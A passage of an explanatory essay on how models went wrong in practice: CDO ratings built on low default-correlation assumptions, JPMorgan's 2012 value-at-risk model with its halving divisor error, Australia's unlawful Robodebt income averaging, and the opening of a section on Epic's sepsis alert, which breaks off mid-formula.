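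With a correlation of 0.3, a bank could buy mezzanine tranches rated BBB, two or three broad grades below the top, and repackage most of them as AAA securities. Another interviewee said the business would not have been profitable at 0.5. The firms whose securities the agencies rated paid the agencies' fees and could switch to a competitor, so one might suspect that the agencies chose a figure that suited those firms.

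MacKenzie's evidence suggests, however, that the original choice of 0.3 was cautious. A study published in 2004 put the average correlation of losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 at only 0.06. Subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, typically backed only 30% to 40% of such a CDO when Standard & Poor's set the figure, but often three-quarters or more by 2004. As with Crater, analysts kept using a number after what it described had changed, and in this case MacKenzie could find nobody who had clearly foreseen the effect.

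The two-step procedure also counted the benefit of diversification twice. A mortgage-backed security already pools thousands of loans from many places, so the effects of individual defaults largely average out within it. The main remaining risk, such as a national fall in house prices, is shared by all the securities, so pooling a hundred of them does little to reduce it.

The one-factor formula shows how large this mistake can be. In the earlier pool, with a correlation of 0.30, a very thin tranche that starts to lose money when losses reach 20% fails about 1 time in 23, whenever M drops below −1.72. If a new CDO collects the same thin tranche from many similar pools, all exposed to the same economy, the tranches all fail together, so the entire collection is lost 1 time in 23. An analyst who enters them into the formula as separate assets with a correlation of 0.30 will calculate that the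 chance of more than half of them failing is only about 1 in 1,200. The top half of the new CDO will therefore seem about 50 times as safe as it is.

Real mortgage pools were not identical, so their tranches' failures were not perfectly correlated. Around 2006, CDO specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and found a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB tranches. They knew their method was crude and they were not responsible for rating these CDOs, so they never wrote up the result, and their colleagues had no written warning from them about the problem.

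Commercial pressure may still have played a part later. Emails that a US Senate subcommittee released in 2010 suggest that agency staff worried about market share and doubted some of the ratings. But the agencies also earned fees on CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs, which a single group handled from start to finish, and there they did look through to the underlying debt. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labour mattered as well as the money, which seems reasonable.

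The default probabilities were wrong too. In June 2006, Standard & Poor's program used a 0.49% probability that a BBB security of this kind would default within three years. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, so the historical records came almost entirely from years of rising house prices.

A rough calculation helps separate the formula's faults from those of its inputs. With a default probability of 0.49% and a correlation of 0.3, the formula puts the odds of a default rate of 56% or more at about 1 in 2.7 million. Raising the correlation to 0.8 shortens the odds to about 1 in 660. Those odds are still long enough to suggest that the default probability was far too low, but the higher correlation removes most of the apparent impossibility without any change to the formula's thin tails. Li's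 own contribution mattered even less, because the agencies had only partly moved from the older single-period models to his version by the time of the crisis, as MacKenzie and Spears point out.

### Buyers who did not look inside

Shallow understanding was more common among investors. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had not used one of its own. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's program and check whether a planned CDO would get its AAA tranches, without analysing correlation independently.

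Many investors relied on ratings because they had to. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers worked under a minimum-rating rule. An AAA grade also made an unfamiliar security look comparable to an ordinary company bond with the same grade, and the security often paid more interest. It is difficult to say how much of the rating's appeal came from its polished form and how much from investors welcoming the result.

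Other people understood the ratings well enough to exploit them. Two interviewees had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn the AAA tranches they wanted. Investors usually demand high yields for securities they consider risky, so this kind of search tends to select the securities whose risk the agencies' models most underestimate, even if the models are accurate on average.

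Before the boom, specialist investors bought the BBB tranches of mortgage securities. They typically spent about a week examining the underlying loans, because they would lose money early if the loans were bad. In 2005 and 2006, CDOs bought about 90% of new BBB tranches of subprime securities, and their managers often had less than a day to study them. Some managers tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they earned their fees only if they filled the pool, and there were too few securities to fill every pool.

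Many banks kept the top tranches, which suggests that insiders did not generally know they were dangerous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official American inquiry, found that securities firms took on a significant share of the risk of their own deals after AIG began to withdraw from insuring them in 2006. Gary Gorton, the Yale professor who had designed AIG's model for analysing CDOs, told the commission that this "just seemed kind of odd". According to MacKenzie, banks kept the safest tranches because they were hard to sell, as they often paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate.

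A trading group at Morgan Stanley had no such stock to clear. Its members were sceptical of the American mortgage market and had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. Between September 2006 and January 2007 they nevertheless took on the risk of the safest tranches of mortgage CDOs, and the bank lost $9 billion on the trade. Holding both positions makes sense if some mortgage securities fail and most survive, but not if nearly all of them fail together. The traders correctly expected mortgage securities to fail but underestimated the correlation between them.

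MacKenzie and Spears suggest that Goldman Sachs avoided the worst losses partly because it estimated default and correlation from market prices instead of past mortgage records. In late 2006, the bank began selling its subprime holdings and betting against the market. MacKenzie and Spears offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, because lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

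During the crisis, protection on the safest tranches of corporate debt became so expensive that the Gaussian copula often could not match the price at any correlation. Banks had assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes them. They changed the formula so that recoveries fall in a bad economy, and after that it matched prices again on most days. Even after American supervisors issued their guidance on model risk in 2011, the formula was still the market standard because traders, accountants and risk controllers all knew how to use it.

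## JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office (CIO) of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, exceeded its risk limit, as measured by the model then in use. Within two weeks, the bank replaced the model. The new one cut the office's reported risk by about half, and the office's traders kept adding to their positions. That year they lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

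Two investigations reconstructed the episode. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) drew on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded phone calls and message exchanges. A task force of the bank's managers, led by senior executive Michael Cavanagh, published its report in January 2013. The reports largely agree about what happened to the model, but the Senate's is much harsher about the motives.

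### One bad day in twenty

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. JPMorgan set the share at 5%, so a daily VaR of $10 million meant the bank expected to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 20.

A common way to calculate value-at-risk (VaR) is to work out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year. With 264 days of market data, the 95% VaR is roughly the 13th-worst result, because 5% of 264 is about 13.

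The VaR figure doesn't show how bad the one day in 20 will be. Suppose two portfolios each have a VaR of $10 million and lose more than that on 5 days out of 100. On those days, the first never loses more than $12 million, while the second once loses $300 million. The method also works badly if the past year was calmer than the next one, and a daily figure is of limited use to an owner who would need months to sell.

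Banks use VaR to limit risk as well as to forecast losses. If a trading desk's VaR rises above its limit, the desk is supposed to reduce its positions or get permission to keep them. A trader who wants to hold larger positions therefore has a reason to prefer a model that gives a lower VaR.

### A hedge that kept growing

The CIO invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in conservative securities. In 2006 it also started a portfolio of credit derivatives, which the bank described as a hedge that would pay out if a recession made the bank's borrowers default. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found this purpose undocumented, unclear and subject to change.

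The portfolio's net face value grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year it earned roughly $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt, which gave the CIO little reason to shrink it. But in December the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

The direct way to comply was to sell derivatives, but that would have meant accepting losses. The traders instead kept most of their holdings and took large positions in the opposite direction, mainly by selling protection against default by financially sound companies. By the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net face value was $157 billion.

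Opposite positions offset each other only if their prices move together, and in May 2005 the prices of the hedge funds' positions did not. The CIO's portfolio had the same weakness, and it was so big that other firms noticed and nicknamed one of the CIO's London traders the "London Whale". Once competitors knew what he held, the CIO could hardly sell without moving the price against itself.

### Two weeks in January

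The traders had complained in 2011 that the existing VaR model overstated their risk. The complaint was reasonable, and anyone with good records could test it. If a VaR figure is too high, losses will exceed it on clearly fewer than 13 days a year.

A mathematician in the CIO's London office built the replacement model for the traders whose positions it would measure. According to the bank's task force, he had never built a VaR model before, and he asked for more support than he got. The model was meant to address the traders' complaint and to meet new international capital rules, known as Basel 2.5, which required banks to improve their models of this kind of risk. In November 2011 he submitted it to the Model Review Group, a central team that had to approve it.

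On 16 January 2012, before the review was finished, the CIO's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million. The CIO's positions also pushed the entire bank over its own limit of $125 million. A week later Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

In internal messages about the breach, staff wrote that a better model was almost ready. One message included an estimate that it would reduce the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million, which implies about $102 million under the old model. Senior staff therefore knew in advance that approving the new model would end the breach.

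CIO staff pressed the Model Review Group to finish its review. On 30 January the group approved the model for the office's use, effective 27 January. The bank's task force found some evidence that the group had rushed because of the pressure, and thought that rushing might have made it more willing to overlook practical faults it had already noticed.

One of these faults was that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. The group approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but the CIO did not. Some of the derivatives also traded so rarely that their recorded price stayed the same for several days. The spreadsheets treated those as days with no price movement, which lowered the measured risk.

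The reviewers tested the new VaR against the portfolio's actual daily profits and losses on only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the mathematician told them that the CIO did not have the data to test more days.

Such a test can show little, as a rough calculation illustrates. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model reports half the true VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 264 days, that means about 54 days instead of 13, a difference a reviewer would easily notice. Over 20 days, it means about four instead of one. The faulty model would still produce two or fewer such days in almost one in five 20-day tests, and a reviewer could reasonably attribute two to chance.

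Federal regulators had issued guidance nine months earlier telling banks to validate their models independently. The bank also needed approval from its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), before using the model for this portfolio, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had not obtained it.

### Dividing by the sum

The best-known mistake came to light only after the bank had abandoned the model in May. To estimate how much the portfolio could lose, the spreadsheets used past changes in the default rates that market prices implied for each company. The mathematician had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

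If the rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 2 and the average of the two rates is 5, so the correct relative change is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The spreadsheet divides by the sum of the rates instead, which gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halves every relative change.

The error halves the VaR if losses are proportional to changes in the rate. A position that loses $3 million for each 10% rise would lose $12 million in the example, but the spreadsheet would record a loss of $6 million. Halving every loss doesn't change how the days rank, so the 13th-worst day stays the same, but its recorded loss is half the correct figure.

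This error may not fully explain why the VaR fell by half. The bank's task force said the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not establish by how much, whether it affected every instrument, or when it had entered the calculation. Similar errors in the correlation estimates would have offset some of the effect. The new model was also meant to produce a lower figure, as the traders had asked. Nobody has published the figure the new model would have produced with the right divisor, so it is still possible that the old model overstated the risk somewhat.

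The mistake probably lasted longer because it made the VaR too low. If the formula had doubled the VaR, the CIO would have been far above its limit, and the traders would have searched the spreadsheets for the reason. The actual formula halved the VaR, so nobody in the office had a motive to check it, just as loan officers on commission have no motive to correct mistaken approvals.

### An unchanged figure for investors

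The CIO's limit stayed at $95 million after the new model took effect. If the new figures were about half the old ones, that limit now permitted positions for which the old model would have calculated a value-at-risk of around $190 million. The bank had in effect doubled the limit without any manager having to sign a request for the increase.

On 13 April the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, close to the previous quarter's $69 million. It did not mention that it had changed the model. On the same day Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and published a revised first-quarter average of $129 million.

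The first figure showed the office comfortably within its limit and its risk hardly changed, while the second showed the same positions averaging 36% above the limit over the quarter. Outsiders could not see this in April, and the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, a briefing for members of Congress, reported concern that the bank's disclosures had not adequately described the risks. The bank announced on the day it restated the VaR that it had lost about $2 billion on the portfolio since the start of April, according to a later order against it by the SEC, the American securities regulator.

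The old model would not have given adequate warning of the losses either. On 10 April, the first trading day after newspapers revealed the size of the positions, the traders reported a loss of about $400 million, six times the new model's average VaR for the quarter and three times the old model's. VaR is not designed to estimate how large a loss beyond its threshold might be, and neither version allowed for the whole market knowing what the CIO would have to sell.

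### A forecast of $6.3 billion

Another of the bank's estimates was much closer to the eventual loss. Its *comprehensive risk measure* was designed to estimate the annual loss that a portfolio should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. In late February 2012, the measure put this loss at about $6.3 billion for the CIO's credit derivatives, two or three times earlier results.

Peter Weiland, a senior risk officer at the CIO, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". A risk figure that triples within weeks may well contain a mistake, but the bank's central modelling staff investigated and attributed the increase to about $33 billion of new positions that the traders had added between January and February. The traders disputed this, and the portfolio kept growing.

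The VaR figures could have served as a check, although they cover one day and much less extreme losses. If daily results follow a bell curve and are independent, a daily VaR of $129 million corresponds to a one-in-1,000-year loss of about $3.8 billion, and a VaR of $67 million to about $2 billion. These conversions are crude and leave out sudden defaults and the cost of selling in a hurry. Still, the new VaR was further from the $6.3 billion than the old one was, which was a reason to look again at the model the bank had just approved.

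CIO staff demanded an explanation when the comprehensive risk measure doubled or tripled, but nobody appears to have demanded one when the VaR halved overnight. NASA's engineers had been similarly selective in questioning the damage predictions for *Columbia*.

The London mathematician also suggested splitting the portfolio in two to lower the comprehensive measure and the capital that regulators required. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations regarded this as gaming the model. Banks routinely look for lawful ways to reduce their capital requirements, so the suggestion does not prove bad faith, but regrouping the same derivatives would not have changed the bank's losses.

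The forecast of $6.3 billion nearly matched the loss of $6.2 billion, which makes the measure look better than it was. A loss of that size was supposed to occur in one year out of 1,000, but it occurred in the year of the forecast. It is more likely that the measure was too low than that the bank was so unlucky. Dismissing the measure was still a mistake, because it correctly showed that the risk was large and rising fast, even if the exact figure was wrong.

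### Limits that nobody enforced

The CIO set limits or warning levels on five measures, including VaR. Two others estimated the loss if *credit spreads*, the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers, widened. Another estimated the loss in a severe market crisis, and the last tracked losses that had already occurred. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio breached the limits or warning levels on all five in the first months of 2012. Between January and the end of April, the CIO exceeded them more than 330 times. By mid-April it was exceeding one of the credit-spread limits by more than 1,000%.

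None of this led the bank to review the portfolio's risk in depth or order the traders to reduce it. Managers raised limits, or let the breaches continue while risk staff worked on a new set of limits. The staff argued for ignoring the credit-spread limit because the measure added up positions in very different companies and so gave a poor picture of the whole. They may have been right, but the five measures had different faults and were unlikely to all be raising false alarms in the same quarter. The portfolio also lost money in January, February and March, more than $700 million in all, so the staff had little reason to blame the breaches on oversensitive limits.

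The people who should have stopped the trading were badly placed to do it. The CIO had no chief risk officer until early 2012, and the person it then appointed had spent most of his career as a trader and investor. Its risk committee met three times in 2011 and had no members from outside the CIO. According to the bank's task force, some of the risk staff felt more answerable to the CIO's managers than to the bank's central risk department. Unlike JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar derivatives, the CIO did not limit how much of any one product its traders could hold.

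Risk staff in this position could record and report a breach, but they could not easily make a profitable office sell positions. They had some of the expertise needed for effective challenge but very little of the independence. The OCC was independent and received notice of several breaches, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OCC did not investigate them either.

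### Belief, pressure or manipulation

The subcommittee concluded that the bank's staff had "manipulated" risk models to downplay the danger. It said the CIO attacked any measure that showed high risk and changed the VaR model to escape a limit.

There is good evidence that people at the bank honestly believed the old model was too cautious. The traders said so months before the January breach, and the mathematician also began his work before the breach. He and his colleagues openly told senior managers how far the VaR would fall, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were secretly rigging the model. The task force treated the wrong divisor as an error in implementing his design, and no published evidence suggests that it was deliberate.

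But sincere belief explains only why the traders asked for a new model, not why the bank approved this one on 30 January with a thin test and manual spreadsheets. The timing suggests pressure, because the office was over its limit and the temporary increase was about to expire. The Model Review Group probably would not have accepted the same spreadsheets and brief test if the new model had doubled the CIO's VaR. The traders would rightly have insisted on a proper test.

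The evidence of deliberate deceit is stronger for the prices that the traders put on their positions. Credit derivatives rarely have a single market price, so the bank normally valued them near the middle of the range that dealers quoted. From late January the CIO's traders increasingly chose values at the favourable end, which hid several hundred million dollars of losses. This would also have made the new VaR model look more accurate, since smaller recorded losses exceed a threshold less often. In 2013 American prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses, but they dropped the charges in 2017. Those charges concerned the prices, and nobody has been prosecuted over the VaR model.

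Both groups of investigators had their own interests. The bank's task force consisted of managers investigating their colleagues, and an account focused on errors in the London office was more comfortable for the New York executives who had raised the limit. The task force was nevertheless frank about the model. Even an early version of its findings, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), called the office's judgement and execution poor and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. The Senate investigators used the case to argue for tighter rules on banks' trading, so an account of manipulation suited them better than one of confusion. Several former London employees refused to be interviewed and lived where an American subpoena could not reach them, so the subcommittee had to infer their motives largely from messages and recorded calls.

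It seems most likely that the reviewers approved the new model because they were under pressure and already believed the old one was wrong. They need not have been dishonest to check the result less thoroughly than they should have. Their colleagues expected it, senior managers were waiting for it, and it would end an embarrassing breach. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate whenever a bank adopts a model that substantially lowers its reported risk. Regulators have less need to investigate models that raise the figure, because traders will do so themselves.

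## Australia's automated welfare debts, 2015 to 2019

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. It had no legal basis for these debts, according to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used an automated system that calculated debts by spreading people's income evenly over time. The fault in this method was easier to find than JPMorgan's wrong divisor, which was buried in a chain of spreadsheets, because finding it required only dividing by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

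The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a longer summary by government officials.

### Dividing by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn nothing. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, sometimes dating it only by financial year (July to June).

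Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed, the department told the recipient to explain why online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. If the income this produced for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

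Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Under simplified rules, the benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She correctly receives A$7,800 over her 13 fortnights on the benefit.

If her employer reported her earnings as covering the whole year, averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. This doesn't matter before January, when she received no benefit, but it reduces her entitlement in each of the 13 later fortnights by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Although she owes nothing, the system records an overpayment of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435.

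Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme. She had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. According to The Conversation, she told the Royal Commission it was "really obvious" that officials had averaged her income over the whole year.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight and, under the simplified rules, for some people whose pay varies. Earnings of A$400 one fortnight and A$600 the next reduce the benefit by A$150 and A$250. The total of A$400 is the same as for two fortnights at the average of A$500. Averaging can also favour the recipient. Earnings of A$200 and then nothing should reduce the benefit by A$50, but an average of A$100 a fortnight doesn't reduce it at all. Large false debts arise mainly when someone works for part of the period and claims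 benefits for the rest.

### Silence as proof

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year officers chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if they could not explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

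Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to force people to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never received one got a debt because they had not replied. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right, without being warned that the system would then spread it over the whole period.

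Recipients had every reason to check the department's figure, but they often lacked the records, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

The reversed burden also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. Human Services said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20% error rate, but neither figure measures accuracy. In trials in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond. At that rate, if averaging gives nearly all non-responders a debt, the department will record almost 60 debts for every 100 people even if it overpaid nobody. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

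### The warnings before the launch

The idea came from a compliance branch at Human Services that was under pressure to find more savings. In June 2014 the branch argued in a paper that the law already allowed averaging, citing a provision that permits it only in specific circumstances. The two officials behind the idea were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful.

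The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, reacted badly when it heard about the plan in October 2014. Its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence this advice reached Human Services at the time, but in January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services its objections in writing. One of Social Services' deputy secretaries later agreed that the advice she had received that month was unequivocal.

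In 2014 Human Services also did its own comparison of averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. That percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or whom they favoured, so some may have been trivial. But with so few matches, the method needed much more testing before anyone sent out demands based on it.

Officials dealt with the legal objection by changing the wording. A Human Services manager removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft briefing. Social Services restored the legal warning, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed that version on 20 February 2015. By 3 March, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. The final proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it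 assessed income and calculated overpayments.

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. To make averaging lawful, parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years before, and the Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition. Without averaging, officials could not achieve the promised savings. An accurate proposal would have put those savings at risk, which helps explain why the warning disappeared within two weeks.

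The savings forecast was weak. Officials had counted 866,857 mismatches over three financial years and assumed that they represented a large sum in unclaimed debts. But a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from each of those years. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money.

### Bad news after the launch

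The trials of May and June 2015 covered 2,600 people, and far more of them failed to respond than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission suggested that either she had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news. The full online system started in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the trials, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files officers had once reviewed in a year.

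Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not collect all the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017, amid many press reports of wrong debts, she wrote to Campbell directly. The same day, Campbell assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income, a statement the Royal Commission called false. The Commission also found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

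People outside government also saw the problem. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, explained the flaw in averaging to the minister in December 2016. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter.

Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before it averaged anyone's income, but he did not reconsider the use of averaging. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but the Royal Commission found that he did not order a comprehensive review.

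The hope of savings explains less of what happened from 2017 onwards. The department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never meet its target. By then, many of the scheme's defenders also had their reputations to protect. The Royal Commission found that Tudge's changes were partly meant to save face. It also found that Campbell had stopped an internal request for legal advice because the answer might have exposed the scheme as unlawful, and had decided that the department should not receive a critical report it had ordered from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers.

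Across successive budgets, the government expected the scheme to save A$4.772 billion. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to set up, run and close, a net loss of A$565 million.

### "A last resort"

Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials defended averaging by saying that the department had always done it, and only as a last resort, after a recipient had failed to supply better information. A lawyer at Social Services endorsed this argument in early 2017 without citing any legislation or case.

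The argument addresses a real problem, because if an agency cannot act without a reply, people who were overpaid can keep the money by ignoring its letters. But Human Services had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers. It had routinely used them, then stopped to save staff time. A missing reply is also not evidence that someone earned the same amount every fortnight. A former head of the department said its chief lawyer had assured her that officials could rely on the best evidence available. The Royal Commission replied that the evidence must also be capable of supporting the decision.

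The defence nevertheless persuaded the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. When he examined the scheme, Social Services gave him its new legal advice but not the advice from 2014. After he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said Human Services had since changed the process to meet the objections. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The system divided people's income correctly, but the available information did not show when they had earned it.

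The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge official decisions, set aside some debts based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average provided too little evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It complied with each decision for the person concerned but continued to average other people's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so a successful challenge did little to help other recipients.

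In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department paid for the advice but neither had it finalised nor acted on it. In 2019 two recipients, Amato and a Ms Masterton, sued in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence, hoping to end her case without a ruling on averaging. But in September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged data could not establish her debt.

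### Refunds, settlements and findings about officials

In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded about A$746 million to some 381,000 people, by the Royal Commission's count, and cancelled the unpaid debts. Doraisamy (2021) reported in *Robodebt class action settlement approved* that the government also agreed to pay A$112 million in a separate class action, without admitting liability. That averaged less than A$300 for each person who had repaid money.

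The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they agreed to the first settlement. In September 2024 two claimants sought to reopen it. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties signed a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to another A$548.5 million, of which up to A$475 million is compensation. Only the roughly 116,000 people who registered for the settlement can be paid. Registrants from whom the government wrongly took money can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving a loss, or submit evidence and claim more.

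The New Daily (2026) put the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount, so the figure seems to include roughly A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

The Royal Commission concluded that a general manager at Human Services had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell called her silence an oversight, which the Commission did not accept. Morrison testified that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue, and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary.

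A sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. Parts of the report went to the public service commission, the anti-corruption commission, the federal police and a law society, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). The misfeasance claim concerned the holders of five senior posts, but the parties settled before trial, so the court did not rule on it. In approving the settlement, Beach said the case was stronger from 2017, when the problems were apparent, than for 2015.

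### Overreliance or an ignored limit

Shallow understanding of the tool explains little of what happened inside government. The calculation was so simple that some official definitions of a model may not cover it. The compliance officials who proposed it understood the arithmetic but misread the law. Recipients, however, could not see how the system had reached its figure.

Automation bias also fits poorly, because in the early online system a debt often arose without any official looking at an output and deciding whether to believe it. Overreliance better describes the department as a whole, which accepted averaged figures as proof for people with irregular work when they were reasonable only for people with steady pay. Some later ministers relied too much on their officials' assurances. Michael Keenan, who took over from Tudge in December 2017, was told that the scheme's legal basis was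 sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its accuracy. The Royal Commission still held that he should have checked, because he knew that averaging could produce wrong debts.

The senior officials who prepared the scheme are best described as having ignored a limit. Before the launch, they had the legal objection in writing from the department responsible for the law. Hindsight is less of a concern here than in many inquiries, because the warning was about this exact proposal and someone removed it from the documents. From early 2015 some officials were also concealing the limit, though the Commission could not conclude that the two compliance officials who helped rewrite the proposal had intended to mislead Cabinet.

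The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that proposals go to Cabinet with any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions behind promised savings. It also recommended that agencies make the rules of their automated systems available to independent experts. That would help people challenge their debts, but it might not have been enough to end Robodebt, because critics had publicly identified the fault by January 2017 and the government continued income averaging for almost three more years.

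## A sepsis alert in American hospitals, 2017 to the present

A hospital alert, unlike a Robodebt demand, takes effect only if a nurse or doctor acts on it. Epic, whose records software serves about half of American patients, offered hospitals a program that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had it. That year University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. They found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that most of its alerts were false. Epic released a clearly better version in 2022, so the 2021 result does not describe the current model.

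Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. The early symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. A reliable warning a few hours ahead would therefore save lives.

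### A score and a threshold

The first version of Epic's model used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

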